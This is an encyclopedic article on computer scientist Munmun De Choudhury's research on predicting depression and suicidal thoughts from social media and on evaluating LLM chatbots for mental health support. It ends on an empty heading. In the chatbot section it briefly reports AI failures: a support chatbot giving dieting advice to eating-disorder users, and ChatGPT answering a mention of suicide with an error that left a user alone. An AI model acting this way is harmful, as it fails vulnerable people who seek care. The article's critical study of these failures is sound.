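# Munmun De Choudhury: career and research, from social media analysis to mental health chatbots

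## Education, posts, laboratory and honors

Munmun De Choudhury is an Indian and American computer scientist who studies how people's online behavior reflects and affects their mental health. She holds the J. Z. Liang professorship in the School of Interactive Computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Since the early 2010s she has studied whether a computer can detect from a person's posts that the person is unwell, and what people should do with that information. People now take the same distress to chatbots, so her career matters to the debate over chatbots and mental health: she had worked on an earlier form of this problem for about ten years before ChatGPT existed. Chatbot companies want advice, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put De Choudhury on its outside council on well-being in October 2025.

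### From Bhopal to Atlanta

De Choudhury grew up in a small town in Tripura, a remote state in northeast India. She earned her bachelor's degree in 2005 at the Maulana Azad National Institute of Technology in Bhopal, on a national science talent scholarship. She then completed a doctorate in computer science at Arizona State University in 2011 under Hari Sundaram. She and Sundaram worked in the university's Arts, Media and Engineering program, which applied several disciplines to digital media.

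She was a research fellow at Rutgers University's School of Communication and Information, then a postdoctoral researcher in the neXus group at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, from 2011 to 2013. She became an assistant professor at Georgia Tech in spring 2014. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Welcome IC Faculty Munmun De Choudhury* (2014), described her as a researcher in computational social science, which uses large records of behavior to answer questions about social life. It did not mention health, although she had already published the depression papers for which she later became known.

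In 2014–15 she was also a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. Georgia Tech promoted her to associate professor in 2020, gave her the Liang chair in January 2025 and made her a full professor that August. She co-leads research on patient-centered care at a pediatric technology center that links Georgia Tech with the hospital system Children's Healthcare of Atlanta.

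### The doctoral work: how people talk online

Her dissertation, *Analyzing the Dynamics of Communication in Online Social Networks*, is in the field now usually called social media analytics, which uses computation to find patterns in what people post online, when they post and whom they talk to. De Choudhury divided online communication into three aspects: the information people exchange, the social engagement that arises from the exchange, and the channel that carries it.

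De Choudhury found that context was a good predictor of whether two people would communicate again, but a weaker predictor of how long a reply would take, which seemed to depend mostly on habit. Patterns of engagement within groups had some power to predict events outside the network, including stock market movements and shifts in political sentiment. On photo and video sites, conversations that her model scored as "interesting" affected who talked to whom afterward.

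That last finding came from *What Makes Conversations Interesting?*, a paper by De Choudhury, Sundaram and colleagues at the 2009 World Wide Web conference. It is a good example of how she worked at the time. The team observed that people return to YouTube videos they have already watched and comment again, and supposed that they come back for the conversation under the video. To study this, the team collected the comments on 132,348 videos in YouTube's "Politics" category over 15 weeks in the summer of 2008, during the US presidential campaign. There were about 89 million comments by nearly 8.9 million people.

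The model had to give every conversation a score for each week. It first grouped the words in the comments into 19 themes, on two assumptions: that a conversation's themes change gradually, and that conversations with many participants in common tend to be about similar things. It then scored people and conversations together. People scored high if others commented after them, if they joined conversations with high-scoring people, and if they wrote on themes that were popular that week. A conversation's score followed the rule

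*C(q) = ψ · P(q−1) + (1 − ψ) · S(q−1) · C(q−1)*

Here *C(q)* is the conversation's score in week *q*, *P(q−1)* is the sum of the previous week's scores for the people likely to comment on it, and *S(q−1)* is the strength of its themes in that previous week. The weight *ψ* ranges from 0, where only the themes count, to 1, where only the participants count. The definition is deliberately circular, since interesting people make a conversation interesting and interesting conversations make their participants interesting. Google's PageRank uses the same logic, ranking a web page highly when highly ranked pages link to it.

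The team had no outside measure of interest to test the scores against, so it checked them against three effects that an interesting conversation should have. Its participants should soon join other conversations on similar themes and comment alongside one another again, and other conversations on the theme should become interesting too. The scores matched these three effects best at delays of 3, 6 and 11 days. De Choudhury and colleagues measured the match by mutual information, a statistic for how much information one quantity gives about another. Their model averaged 0.83, against 0.41 for three simpler methods (counting comments, counting newcomers, and running PageRank on the links between conversations that shared participants). In the last three weeks, which were crowded with campaign news, the people with the highest scores were often not the ones who wrote the most, a difference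 that a simple count would miss.

The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the third consequence is itself a set of the model's own scores. The researchers also did not ask any YouTube users whether a conversation was interesting. They showed that the score predicts later patterns of participation better than a comment count does, which is a narrower result than the title suggests. That hardly mattered for the uses they proposed, which were ranking blog posts, deciding which videos a site should keep ready for fast delivery, and setting advertising prices. The paper does not mention illness, but it already uses the kinds of data that De Choudhury's later research relied on: the words people use, the timing of their posts and the pattern of replies. When she turned from inferring interest to inferring depression, she needed an independent measure to check her results against, and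 a good one is hard to get.

### Microsoft and the turn to health

De Choudhury began researching health in Redmond, with two 2013 papers that used Twitter posts. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) proposed using such posts to complement the surveys that estimate how common depression is. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues tried to detect the illness in individual users.

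For the second job, researchers use a classifier, a program trained on labeled examples to sort new cases into groups. They train it on posts from people they believe are depressed and people they believe are not, so its results can be no more reliable than those labels. Training identifies the features that separate the two groups, such as word choice or the hour of posting, and the program uses them to assign a new person to one group or the other.

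Her Microsoft co-authors had expertise that she did not. Eric Horvitz is an AI researcher who also trained as a physician. Scott Counts studied social media as a record of behavior. Michael Gamon is a computational linguist, a useful background for research in which most of the evidence is text.

### The laboratory and its people

De Choudhury founded and still directs the Social Dynamics and Wellbeing Lab (SocWeB) at Georgia Tech. The lab uses social media data to understand mental health and to design technology that might improve it. Its work draws on computing, psychology, psychiatry and public health, and depends heavily on outside partners. In 2021 ACM-W, the Association for Computing Machinery's group supporting women in computing, counted more than 150 of her co-authors from over ten disciplines. By mid-2024, dblp's bibliography page *Munmun De Choudhury* listed 133 conference papers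 and 49 journal articles. Her funding from grants, gifts and contracts has grown from over $14 million by 2021 to more than $42 million since, part of it from technology companies.

Individual projects have small staffs by comparison. Georgia Tech's *Team* page for one project lists De Choudhury, two doctoral students, two master's students and a research engineer. The doctoral students work on online harassment and on what makes social media harmful or helpful to its users. One master's student is building a classifier to identify loneliness in Instagram conversations.

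Several of De Choudhury's former students have shaped the field, and much of the criticism of this research has come from her lab, which did much to start it. Stevie Chancellor, who earned her doctorate in 2019 according to Georgia Tech, studied how communities that promote eating disorders got around Instagram's moderation. She and De Choudhury then wrote a critical review of the methods researchers use to predict mental illness from social media posts, and she worked with a larger group on a paper about the ethical tensions in such prediction. She later joined the faculty of the University of Minnesota.

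Koustuv Saha worked with De Choudhury on questions of cause and effect, including a 2019 study of how people's posts change after they start psychiatric medication. He also led a study of whether people post differently once they know that researchers are watching, a concern for any research that relies on volunteers' data. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Illinois, where he advises doctoral students.

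Sachin Pendse's papers, most of them written with De Choudhury and Neha Kumar, approach the subject from the perspective of people seeking help. Kumar, who is also at Georgia Tech, studies technology in communities that its designers tend to overlook. The three wrote about the people who keep technology-based support running, what callers experience when they seek help in a crisis, and how institutions shape the way people describe their own illness. This work relies more on interviews and close reading than on classifiers. It let the group study what a support service is like to use, which matters a great deal once the service is a chatbot.

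The psychiatrist Michael Birnbaum provided access to patients diagnosed by clinicians, which the Twitter studies had lacked. He and De Choudhury have published together on psychiatric hospitalization, on patients who discuss their social media with a therapist, and on how people with schizophrenia feel about software that predicts their relapses. Birnbaum also co-wrote a 2019 paper on gaps in the field's methods, which compared different sources of diagnostic labels. De Choudhury's student Sindhu Ernala was its first author. The collaboration with Birnbaum probably did more than any of De Choudhury's others to connect the research with clinical practice.

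Since 2023 the lab has also studied large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text to produce text and that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. A classifier returns a label, which a researcher can compare with a diagnosis and which the person concerned may never see, whereas an LLM replies to the person, and there may be many acceptable replies and many harmful ones. The group's first papers on LLMs, according to the dblp entries for 2023, covered AI-written misinformation and chatbots' answers to polarizing questions. De Choudhury a paper on mental health with Pendse and Kumar later that year. In her current research statement, Georgia Tech's *Munmun De Choudhury*, she names the reliability of LLMs as a concern, along with their fit with the expertise of clinicians and of people with lived experience, meaning those who know a condition or a service at first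 hand.

### Honors

In 2019 De Choudhury received her first major honor, the Junior Scientific Award for early-career researchers, from the Complex Systems Society, whose members study systems of many interacting parts. In 2021 she received the Rising Star Award from ACM-W, which goes to a woman whose early-career research has had a significant impact on computing. The selection committee credited her with laying the foundation for a new line of research into the responsible use of social media to measure and improve health and well-being.

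De Choudhury's work from her Microsoft years has received two test-of-time awards, which recognize papers with lasting influence. The Web Science Trust gave its first such award in 2022 to the 2013 study of depression in populations. In Georgia Tech's *Inaugural Award Recognizes Paper's Lasting Impact on Mental Health Research*, De Choudhury said that when the team wrote it, "little did we know what it meant for times to come." The second award came in 2023 from the International Conference on Web and Social Media, the main annual meeting on social media research, which she had chaired in 2020. It was probably for *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, which had appeared at that conference ten years earlier. The two papers are easy to confuse because they share a year, a data source and three authors.

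Her other recent honors all come from the ACM and recognize her work as a whole. Its special interest group on computer-human interaction, SIGCHI, gave her its Societal Impact Award in 2023. In 2024 it elected her to the SIGCHI Academy, an honorary group of people who have made substantial and original contributions to the field. The ACM named her a Distinguished Member in 2025, a grade for technical achievement and service that requires nomination by peers and is limited to about the top tenth of members. She credited "so many of my students and research collaborators" for the work behind that honor. According to Georgia Tech's *ACM Accolades Continue for School of IC Faculty*, Shaowen Bardzell, who chairs De Choudhury's school, received the same three honors in the same years. De Choudhury has also won more than a dozen prizes and honorable mentions for individual papers from the ACM and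 from AAAI, the main American society for AI research.

None of De Choudhury's major awards comes from a medical body. The awards are good evidence that she opened a field and that other computer scientists followed her into it. Evidence on whether a program can recognize depression well enough to help a patient has to come from the depression studies themselves.

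## Predicting depression and suicidal thoughts from social media posts

In *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury and colleagues tried to predict who would become depressed, using a year of each person's tweets from before the illness began. Much of the later research followed a similar design.

### The 2013 depression study

The team recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In September and October 2012, 1,583 people in the United States each earned 90 cents for filling in a survey. The survey consisted mainly of the CES-D, a 20-item depression screening test, scored from 0 to 60, that asks how often in the past week a person had experiences such as loneliness or crying spells. Participants also took a second depression test and answered questions about any past diagnosis, and 637 agreed to share a public Twitter account.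 The team dropped those who had rushed, whose two test scores disagreed, or whose depression had begun outside a set period, which left 476 people. With a cutoff of 22 on the CES-D, 171 of them counted as depressed and 305 did not.

The researchers write that all 476 people reported a diagnosis of depression, yet they describe the 305 in the comparison group as having little or no sign of it. If both statements are true, the classifier separated people who were still unwell from people who had recovered, which is a different task from separating depressed people from healthy ones.

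The 476 people had written about 2.2 million tweets. For each person and each day, the team measured:

- activity, including the number of posts, the share that were replies, and an "insomnia index" that compared posts at night with posts during the day;
- the person's network, such as the number of followers and how many of the person's contacts also wrote to one another;
- emotion and style, mostly from a standard dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories;
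- words associated with depression, which the team drew from 900,000 questions and answers on Yahoo! Answers, and the names of antidepressants.

The team summarized each measure over the year by its average, variance, recent direction and irregularity. Together with age, gender, education and income, this gave 188 numbers per person. The differences between the two groups fit the clinical picture of depression. The depressed group posted 38% less than the other group, used first-person pronouns 68% more, was more active late in the evening and had about 27 followers on average, compared with 45 in the other group.

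The best classifier was a support vector machine, which represents each person as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The team trained it on nine-tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotated the tenths until everyone had been in a test group, and ran the whole procedure 100 times. The classifier put 72% of people in the right group, compared with 64% for labeling everyone "not depressed". Its precision, the share of flagged people who were in the depressed group, was 0.74. Its recall, the share of the depressed group that it flagged, was 0.63. Using depression vocabulary alone gave 69% accuracy, while using only age, gender, education and income gave 51%.

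### What a flag would mean outside the sample

Precision depends on how common a condition is among the people tested. In this sample, 36% counted as depressed, far more than in the general population. The researchers did not estimate how the classifier would perform in that population, so the following calculation uses their figures but is not theirs.

The classifier's recall of 0.629 means that it correctly flagged about 108 of the 171 depressed people. Its precision of 0.742 means that 74.2% of the people it flagged were depressed, so it flagged about 145 people, including 37 who were not depressed. Those 37 were 12% of the comparison group, so the classifier's specificity, the share of people without depression whom it correctly did not flag, was about 88%.

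Now take 1,000 Twitter users, half of them men and half women. The researchers cite yearly rates of major depression in North America of 3–5% for men and 8–10% for women, which makes about 65 depressed people in the 1,000. The share of flags that would be right is

*recall × rate / (recall × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)) = 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.115) ≈ 26%*

The classifier would flag about 156 people, roughly three-quarters of them wrongly. It would correctly flag 41 depressed people and miss 24 others.

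The real result might be worse, because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. A recall of 63% and a specificity of 88% would give an accuracy of 79% in the sample, not the reported 72%. With the same recall, the reported accuracy implies a specificity of 78%, and then only about one flag in six would be correct. A screening questionnaire in a doctor's office also produces false alarms, but the next step there is a conversation with someone who came for care, whereas a person whose tweets a program has scanned may not have sought any help.

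In a companion study from the same year, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz used what new mothers had posted before giving birth to predict whose online behavior would change most afterward. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, De Choudhury (2025) links postpartum depression to less positive emotion, more negative emotion and more first-person pronouns in mothers' posts. But an extreme change in how a mother posts is not a diagnosis of depression, since a newborn disrupts most people's habits.

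### From mental health forums to SuicideWatch

At Georgia Tech, De Choudhury shifted her research from depression to suicidal thoughts and from Twitter to Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms in forums devoted to single topics. Most people with a mental illness never consider suicide. In *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media*, De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues (2016) tried to identify what distinguishes those who later do.

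They collected nine months of 2014 posts from 14 mental health forums and from SuicideWatch, a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They found 440 users who posted only in the mental health forums from February to August and then posted in SuicideWatch between August and November. For comparison, they randomly chose 440 of the 28,831 users who had posted in the mental health forums but never in SuicideWatch during that time.

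A simple comparison of the two groups' words would mislead, because someone who writes "useless" probably writes many other bleak things too. The team therefore used matching, which compares people who had some experience with similar people who did not, to estimate the effect of the experience without an experiment. (The lab later reused the method in a study of AI companions.) Here the "experience" was writing a particular word, and the procedure had four steps:

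1. Choose a word or two-word phrase, and separate the people who used it from those who did not.
2. From everything else that each person wrote earlier, estimate how likely that person was to use it. This probability is the propensity score.
3. Sort people into ten bands by propensity score, so that users and non-users of the word within a band have similar histories. Drop any band with too few of either to compare.
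4. Within each band, compare how many users and non-users of the word went on to post in SuicideWatch, then average the differences.

The team analyzed 11,278 words and phrases this way. Earlier use of "depression" was associated with a 30% higher likelihood of later posting in SuicideWatch, "suicide" with a 32% higher likelihood and "no friends" with a 51% higher likelihood. Phrases such as "counseling" and "i agree" were associated with a likelihood at least 50% lower. The people who moved to SuicideWatch also wrote more about themselves, adapted their style less to the forum and wrote fewer but longer posts, which received fewer upvotes.

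These averages hide differences between bands. "Stressed" was associated with a 44% higher likelihood in one band and a 33% lower likelihood in another, so the same word can signal higher or lower risk depending on who writes it. With so many tests, some results will also be due to chance, which may explain why "shirt" is among the 70 strongest warning signs.

Matching could balance only what people had written, so it could not account for a lost job or a breakup that nobody mentioned. Members of a forum also influence one another, which violates another assumption of the method. For both reasons, De Choudhury and colleagues wrote that they could not make "any causal claims." In her 2025 chapter, however, she describes the same language as "causally associated" with emerging suicidal thoughts, which goes further than the study allows.

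Posting on SuicideWatch is also an imperfect measure of suicidal thoughts. The team asked a clinical psychologist and two SuicideWatch moderators to confirm that the forum's posts were about suicidal thoughts, but nobody assessed the people who wrote them. Some people post there because they are worried about a friend or relative, and *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts*, a study of the same forum, warns that those who post are not necessarily suicidal themselves. Others may have suicidal thoughts and never post there. The researchers argued that few suicidal posts appear in the other forums because moderators redirect them. Yet 143 of the 880 users had written the word "suicide," so for some people the move to SuicideWatch may not have marked the start of suicidal thoughts.

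According to De Choudhury, a classifier built on these signs was 81% accurate. Chance accuracy was 50% because half the sample had gone on to post in SuicideWatch. In the forums, only about 1.5% of users did. If the classifier were equally accurate for users who did and didn't, about 6 of every 100 forum users it flagged would go on to post in SuicideWatch. This estimate is again calculated from the published figures and is not a finding of the study.

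In a later study, De Choudhury and Kiciman applied matching to the comments people received. Comments that expressed esteem or connected the person with others were associated with a lower risk of later suicidal posts. This result is arguably the more useful one, since a forum can encourage supportive replies without labeling anyone.

### Testing the labels on patients

A SuicideWatch post is a proxy label, a stand-in for a diagnosis. Proxy labels are easy to collect in large numbers, while clinical labels, which are diagnoses made by clinicians, require the cooperation of hospitals and patients. Most researchers had used proxies, but a classifier trained and tested on the same proxy can score well and still be poor at identifying the illness.

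In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019), De Choudhury's lab trained three classifiers for schizophrenia on Twitter data, each using a different common proxy for a diagnosis. They trained a fourth on data from patients whom clinicians had diagnosed in structured interviews. They first tested each classifier on data like its own training data, then tested all four on 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers whose data had not been used in training.

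| Label used in training | People with that label | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on the 29 | AUC on the 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia support organization | 861 | 89% | 21% | 0.20 |
| States a diagnosis on Twitter | 412 | 72% | 48% | 0.38 |
| States a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 153 | 80% | 55% | 0.51 |
| Has a clinician's diagnosis | 68 | 72% | 76% | 0.82 |

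AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The classifier that seemed best at first performed worst on patients, identifying 2 of the 20 patients and wrongly flagging 5 of the 9 healthy volunteers.

The mistakes help explain why. The first and third classifiers had picked up public talk about illness, which the patients did little of. The first gave weight to words such as "stigma," "illness" and "mental health," which are common among people who campaign about schizophrenia, work with it or care for someone who has it. It flagged a healthy volunteer who had mentioned being "mentally ill" in passing. The third missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

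The test included only 29 people, and calling all of them patients would have been right 69% of the time. That is more accurate than all three proxy classifiers and only two people short of the classifier trained on patients. The proxy and patient data also differed in source as well as labels. The proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook, often from private accounts. Ernala and colleagues justified pooling the two sites by measuring how similar their language was, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The healthy volunteers' posts on the two sites scored 0.84. On a similar measure, tweets by the support organization's followers scored 0.91 against the patients' posts, but the team took that gap as a sign that the data differed. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the change of site, though a program trained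 on convenient public data would have failed a clinic's patients whatever the cause.

The result weakens much earlier work, including De Choudhury's own. The 2016 study relied on where people posted, and Ernala and colleagues count membership of a support forum as the same kind of proxy as following an organization. The result applies less to the 2013 depression study. No clinician examined its participants, but its labels came from a questionnaire that clinicians use, and the 2019 test did not cover labels of that kind.

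*Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) showed how widespread the problem was. Of the 75 studies it reviewed, 25 used membership of a community or network as a label, and one used diagnostic codes from medical records. In 33 studies, the researchers accepted their first set of labels without checking them. Only 32 reported all five basic details that another team would need to repeat the work, such as the number of features. Researchers also very rarely reported specificity, which clinicians need to work out how many flags would be false. The review cites the 2013 depression study as a good example because it defined depression from clinical research and screened its participants. The praise is reasonable, although De Choudhury is an author of both papers.

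Her lab responded to these problems by working with patients. Since 2018, she and clinicians at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, have recruited more than 350 people with psychotic disorders who agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records. The resulting program compares each person with their own past and looks for changes that might precede a relapse. This approach avoids the proxy problem and much of the consent problem, but it makes the study far smaller and slower.

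### Consent, surveillance and the response to a flag

The people in the 2013 study had agreed to let researchers analyze their tweets, but the 2016 study used posts from 880 Reddit users without asking them. The team had approval from an ethics board, removed identifying details and paraphrased the example posts in its paper. Still, people who post in a support forum usually write for others with similar problems rather than for researchers. De Choudhury now takes a stricter view, saying that "simply because data is public it does not indicate it is ethical" to build prediction models with it.

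Consent is a harder problem when a company makes the predictions, because it can scan all its users. Chancellor and De Choudhury noted that Facebook had already adopted similar methods for suicide prevention. Public Health Post's *The Public's Health* described a hypothetical social network that looks for suicidal users only to help them. The case for this screening is strong, since people accept intrusion for much smaller benefits than saving a life. But the network would also send alerts to people who are not suicidal, and people with depression might start to avoid social media and lose whatever support they had found there.

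In *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum et al., 2019), De Choudhury's group sorted ethical objections to such predictions into three areas: the gap between ethics committees and the people under study, problems of method such as bias and privacy, and the consequences for patients, clinicians and others. The group called on researchers to involve clinicians and the people whose mental health they predict, disclose how they designed their studies, and discuss ethics beyond what a committee requires.

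The hardest question is who should act when a program flags someone as at risk, and how sure they must be. De Choudhury still treated both parts as open in 2025. She wrote that even a program that detects relapse in schizophrenia with 85% accuracy might not help a clinician decide about a particular patient, and that anyone who deploys such tools would have to work out whether a "duty to rescue" applies.

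In a 2024 review, Owen, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, and his co-authors also wrote that reliable prediction was still to come, perhaps in the next decade. Meanwhile, researchers have tried to detect suicidal thoughts earlier. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025), they looked for thoughts that Reddit users had not yet stated openly. They combined each user's full posting history with the replies the user received and the content around them, for 500 people at risk and 500 others. Including other people's words is a real advance on the early classifiers, which relied mainly on the person's own. But the 500 others had never taken part in a conversation about mental health, so a classifier can separate the two groups partly by recognizing distress in general, and most people in distress are not suicidal.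 The 2016 test was harder and more realistic because both groups had taken part in such conversations.

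## Studying chatbots as mental health support

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose LLM chatbot that was not designed for therapy. People in distress soon used it for emotional support, and some wrote on Reddit that it had saved their lives. A year later, *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar, 2023) reviewed what LLMs might do in four settings: therapy, crisis lines, psychiatric clinics and remote care.

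### The 2023 case for and against

They saw access as the main benefit. More than half of US counties have no psychiatrist, while a chatbot is available at any hour. Someone who is ashamed of a problem may also find it easier to type it to a chatbot. LLMs could also help the people who give care by suggesting wording to volunteers in training, directing callers to volunteers with the right background, or summarizing therapy sessions so that clinicians spend less time on notes.

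The first harm De Choudhury and colleagues discussed concerned trust. The bond between therapist and client is a key predictor of whether therapy works, and they argued that a chatbot lacks the capacity for a real emotional connection and misses cues such as facial expressions and pauses. Chatbots that take voice and video have since weakened the point about cues. Developers also cannot fully control what an LLM writes. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association shut down a support chatbot that had given users dieting advice. Its supplier had added AI to the product without the knowledge of the association's staff. LLMs can also pick up bias from medical records, such as the tendency to overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients. Training a chatbot for crisis work requires records of real crises, which callers may not have agreed to share.

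The three concluded that LLM tools cannot replace therapists or health workers, however well developers tune them, and that a machine alone cannot stand in for a real person in moments of distress. They wanted human experts to make the final decisions and independent bodies to set standards for each use. In 2023, their case against replacing people rested mainly on an argument about what care is, plus a few known failures, because hardly anyone had measured what happened to people who used these chatbots.

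### What users said helped, and what failed

Next, for *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024), including De Choudhury, held interviews of about an hour each with 21 people who had used LLM chatbots for mental health support. The interviewees lived in ten countries, and 15 were in their twenties. Most had seen a mental health professional at some point. They used ChatGPT, Replika, Pi and Bard, Google's chatbot until early 2024. All had first used chatbots for programming, coursework or out of curiosity, and turned to them for support later, often when nobody else was available.

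Much of the benefit came from not having to talk to another person. Interviewees raised subjects they had kept from friends and therapists, including erectile dysfunction and thoughts of revenge. One man liked that he could delete a conversation if he felt judged. Another said that a therapist had once passed on his secrets, and that a chatbot never would. People with ADHD also used ChatGPT to break an overwhelming task into steps, and two men said its guidance had helped them lose weight.

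When the chatbots failed, it was often because they didn't account for the user's situation or culture. ChatGPT kept offering productivity tips to a woman who needed rest. It recommended a therapist to a Nigerian man, when people around him would have told him to pray. A Korean student compared it to "a person in California," helpful but poor at reflecting his culture. Several people wrote in English because the chatbots handled their own languages badly, although they found it harder to describe distress in English.

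Safety features also caused problems. When one woman mentioned suicide, ChatGPT returned an error instead of a reply, which left her feeling alone. But a chatbot that never ends a conversation has risks too. Another woman, who felt loved by her chatbot, was frightened when an update made it less willing to talk to her as a lover. De Choudhury now studies when a chatbot should end a conversation, in a Google-funded project.

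Song and colleagues proposed "therapeutic alignment" as a goal for designers, meaning that an AI system should reflect the values that make human support effective. They took twelve such values from psychotherapy research, including empathy, acceptance without judgment, and a shared understanding of what is causing the distress. They argued that alignment depends on the user as well as the software. Some interviewees found a chatbot's constant acceptance reassuring, while others found it fake. The researchers therefore recommended that designers set clear end points for sessions, tell users what the chatbot cannot do, and assume that people will use any general-purpose chatbot for mental health if they can.

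The idea is useful, but nobody can yet score a chatbot on it, and the values can conflict. Endless acceptance may comfort a person while confirming a harmful belief, a risk that some interviewees noticed. The interviews can show how chatbots help and fail but not how often, and everyone in the sample was willing to discuss their chatbot use. The team suggested that future studies recruit people whom a chatbot had harmed.

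### Comparing chatbots with experts

To measure how well AI models perform, the lab turned to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score and compare models. Its first detailed benchmark on psychiatric care was Psych-ADR, which covers adverse reactions to psychiatric drugs. In *Lived Experience Not Found*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2024) selected Reddit posts from 2019, before people commonly used LLMs to write. Two doctors and a medical student labeled each post, and all three initially agreed on only 48% of them. After they resolved their disagreements, 239 posts remained, of which 133 described a drug reaction. The most experienced doctor then wrote a reply to each of the 133.

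The team tested nine models: GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two medical models built on Llama, OpenBioLLM and Med42. When given no worked examples, Claude 3 Opus was the best at spotting a reaction and was right on 77% of posts. But it reported a reaction in 42% of the posts that had none, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 97%. Such a false alarm could lead a patient to stop taking a drug that works.

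To compare advice, the team had GPT-4o break each model's reply into separate strategies, such as changing a dose, and judge whether each one agreed with the doctor's reply. The score for a reply was

*alignment = strategies that agree with the doctor's reply / all strategies in the model's reply*

OpenBioLLM had the highest average, 70.86%, and the larger Llama model had the lowest, 54.71%. People who checked a sample of these judgments mostly agreed with them, but a second automatic measure gave much lower scores, from 37% to 57%. Most of the advice that did not match was general, such as eating well and sleeping regularly. Under this rule, any strategy the doctor left out counts against the model, even if another doctor would have recommended it. Given how often the three experts initially disagreed, some of OpenBioLLM's unmatched 29% is probably a difference of opinion.

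The second score, actionability, measures whether advice is practical, relevant to the person, specific and clear. For each quality, the team counted the strategies that had it and also agreed with the doctor, then divided by the total number of strategies in the reply. The average of the four results was 0.46 for the doctor and about 0.40 for the models, a reported gap of 12.32%. The doctor's advice was much more practical, at 0.83 against 0.57–0.68 for the models, but all nine models gave clearer advice. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, because models lose credit for disagreeing with the doctor, while the doctor's own advice cannot lose credit this way. Chandra and colleagues attributed the models' weaknesses to a lack of lived experience, a possible explanation that the benchmark does not test.

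Psych-ADR scores single replies, whereas a person in distress usually has a conversation. In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 2,284 whole conversations, half with OpenAI's o1 and half with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The paper appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2026, but the models are from around the start of 2025. Each conversation worked as follows:

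1. GPT-4o played a patient, using the facts of one of 181 mental health cases from US medical exam questions. The team also gave the patient a personality trait, a level of health knowledge, an intention and a goal.
2. The patient's first message drew on the two most relevant facts of the case. After that, the patient disclosed a fact only if the chatbot asked about it.
3. The chatbot moved through five stages: building trust, gathering information, explaining a diagnosis, planning what to do and responding to emotions.
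4. At each turn the program drafted three messages, dropped any that repeated earlier ones and sent one of the rest. It moved to the next stage after five turns, or sooner if every draft was a repeat.

The team then compared the chatbot's diagnosis, made without a list of options, with the exam's answer. Both models named the exact diagnosis in about 31% of conversations. When the team accepted any answer in the right broad category, o1 scored 68% and R1 64%. The models usually recognized the general kind of problem but often missed the specific disorder, and treatment can depend on that.

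An LLM judge also rated how well each chatbot conveyed the patient's risk, the seriousness of the problem and the benefits of acting on it, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The averages ranged from 2.45 to 3.04, and R1 did better on all three. Both chatbots' responses were well above the reading level that health organizations recommend. R1's exact diagnoses were about 30% less accurate in longer conversations, although those conversations may have involved harder cases.

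These results are for o1 and R1 running inside a program that the researchers built, in which GPT-4o also handled some of the chatbot's tasks. ChatGPT users would not encounter that program. The study had no human clinicians interview the same simulated patients, so nobody knows how far above 31% a psychiatrist would score.

Three other papers co-authored by De Choudhury tested how language models handle counseling, stigma and addiction. Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2025) tested 22 general and medical models on CounselingBench, which is based on a US counseling exam. The best passed the minimum standard but fell short of experts, especially on core counseling skills and ethics. Dutta, Magu and colleagues (2026) audited open-weight models and found that several widely used ones endorsed harmful stereotypes about people with mental illness when asked to justify them, and that standard moderation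 tools often missed such replies. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about opioid addiction to five LLMs while posing as patients, caregivers and practitioners. Patients and caregivers got more supportive replies than practitioners but 19% less factual content, so the supportive replies may leave out information that a patient needs.

The scores from Psych-ADR and the simulated conversations do not describe the chatbots of late 2026, since all eleven models in those two studies date from early 2025 or before. Other researchers have tested newer models with different questions. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, using grading criteria written by physicians. *HealthBench-Psych* also argues that exam-style diagnosis is a poor guide to how people seek help, which is a fair objection to the 31% figure too.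 In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), from the company Sword Health and two Portuguese research institutes, had models conduct whole therapy conversations with simulated patients, and compared the patients' messages with text written by people to check how realistic they were.

*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which De Choudhury co-wrote with 15 others, criticizes such tests more broadly. It examines 135 recent computational linguistics papers. Many used generic measures that give little evidence of whether a tool is clinically sound, and few involved mental health professionals much. The paper proposes separate standards for tools that assess people, tools that try to help them and tools that summarize information. Psych-ADR does fairly well by these standards because clinicians wrote its answers and helped define its measures,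 but the simulated conversations do less well because no patient took part in them.

### After people take up an AI companion

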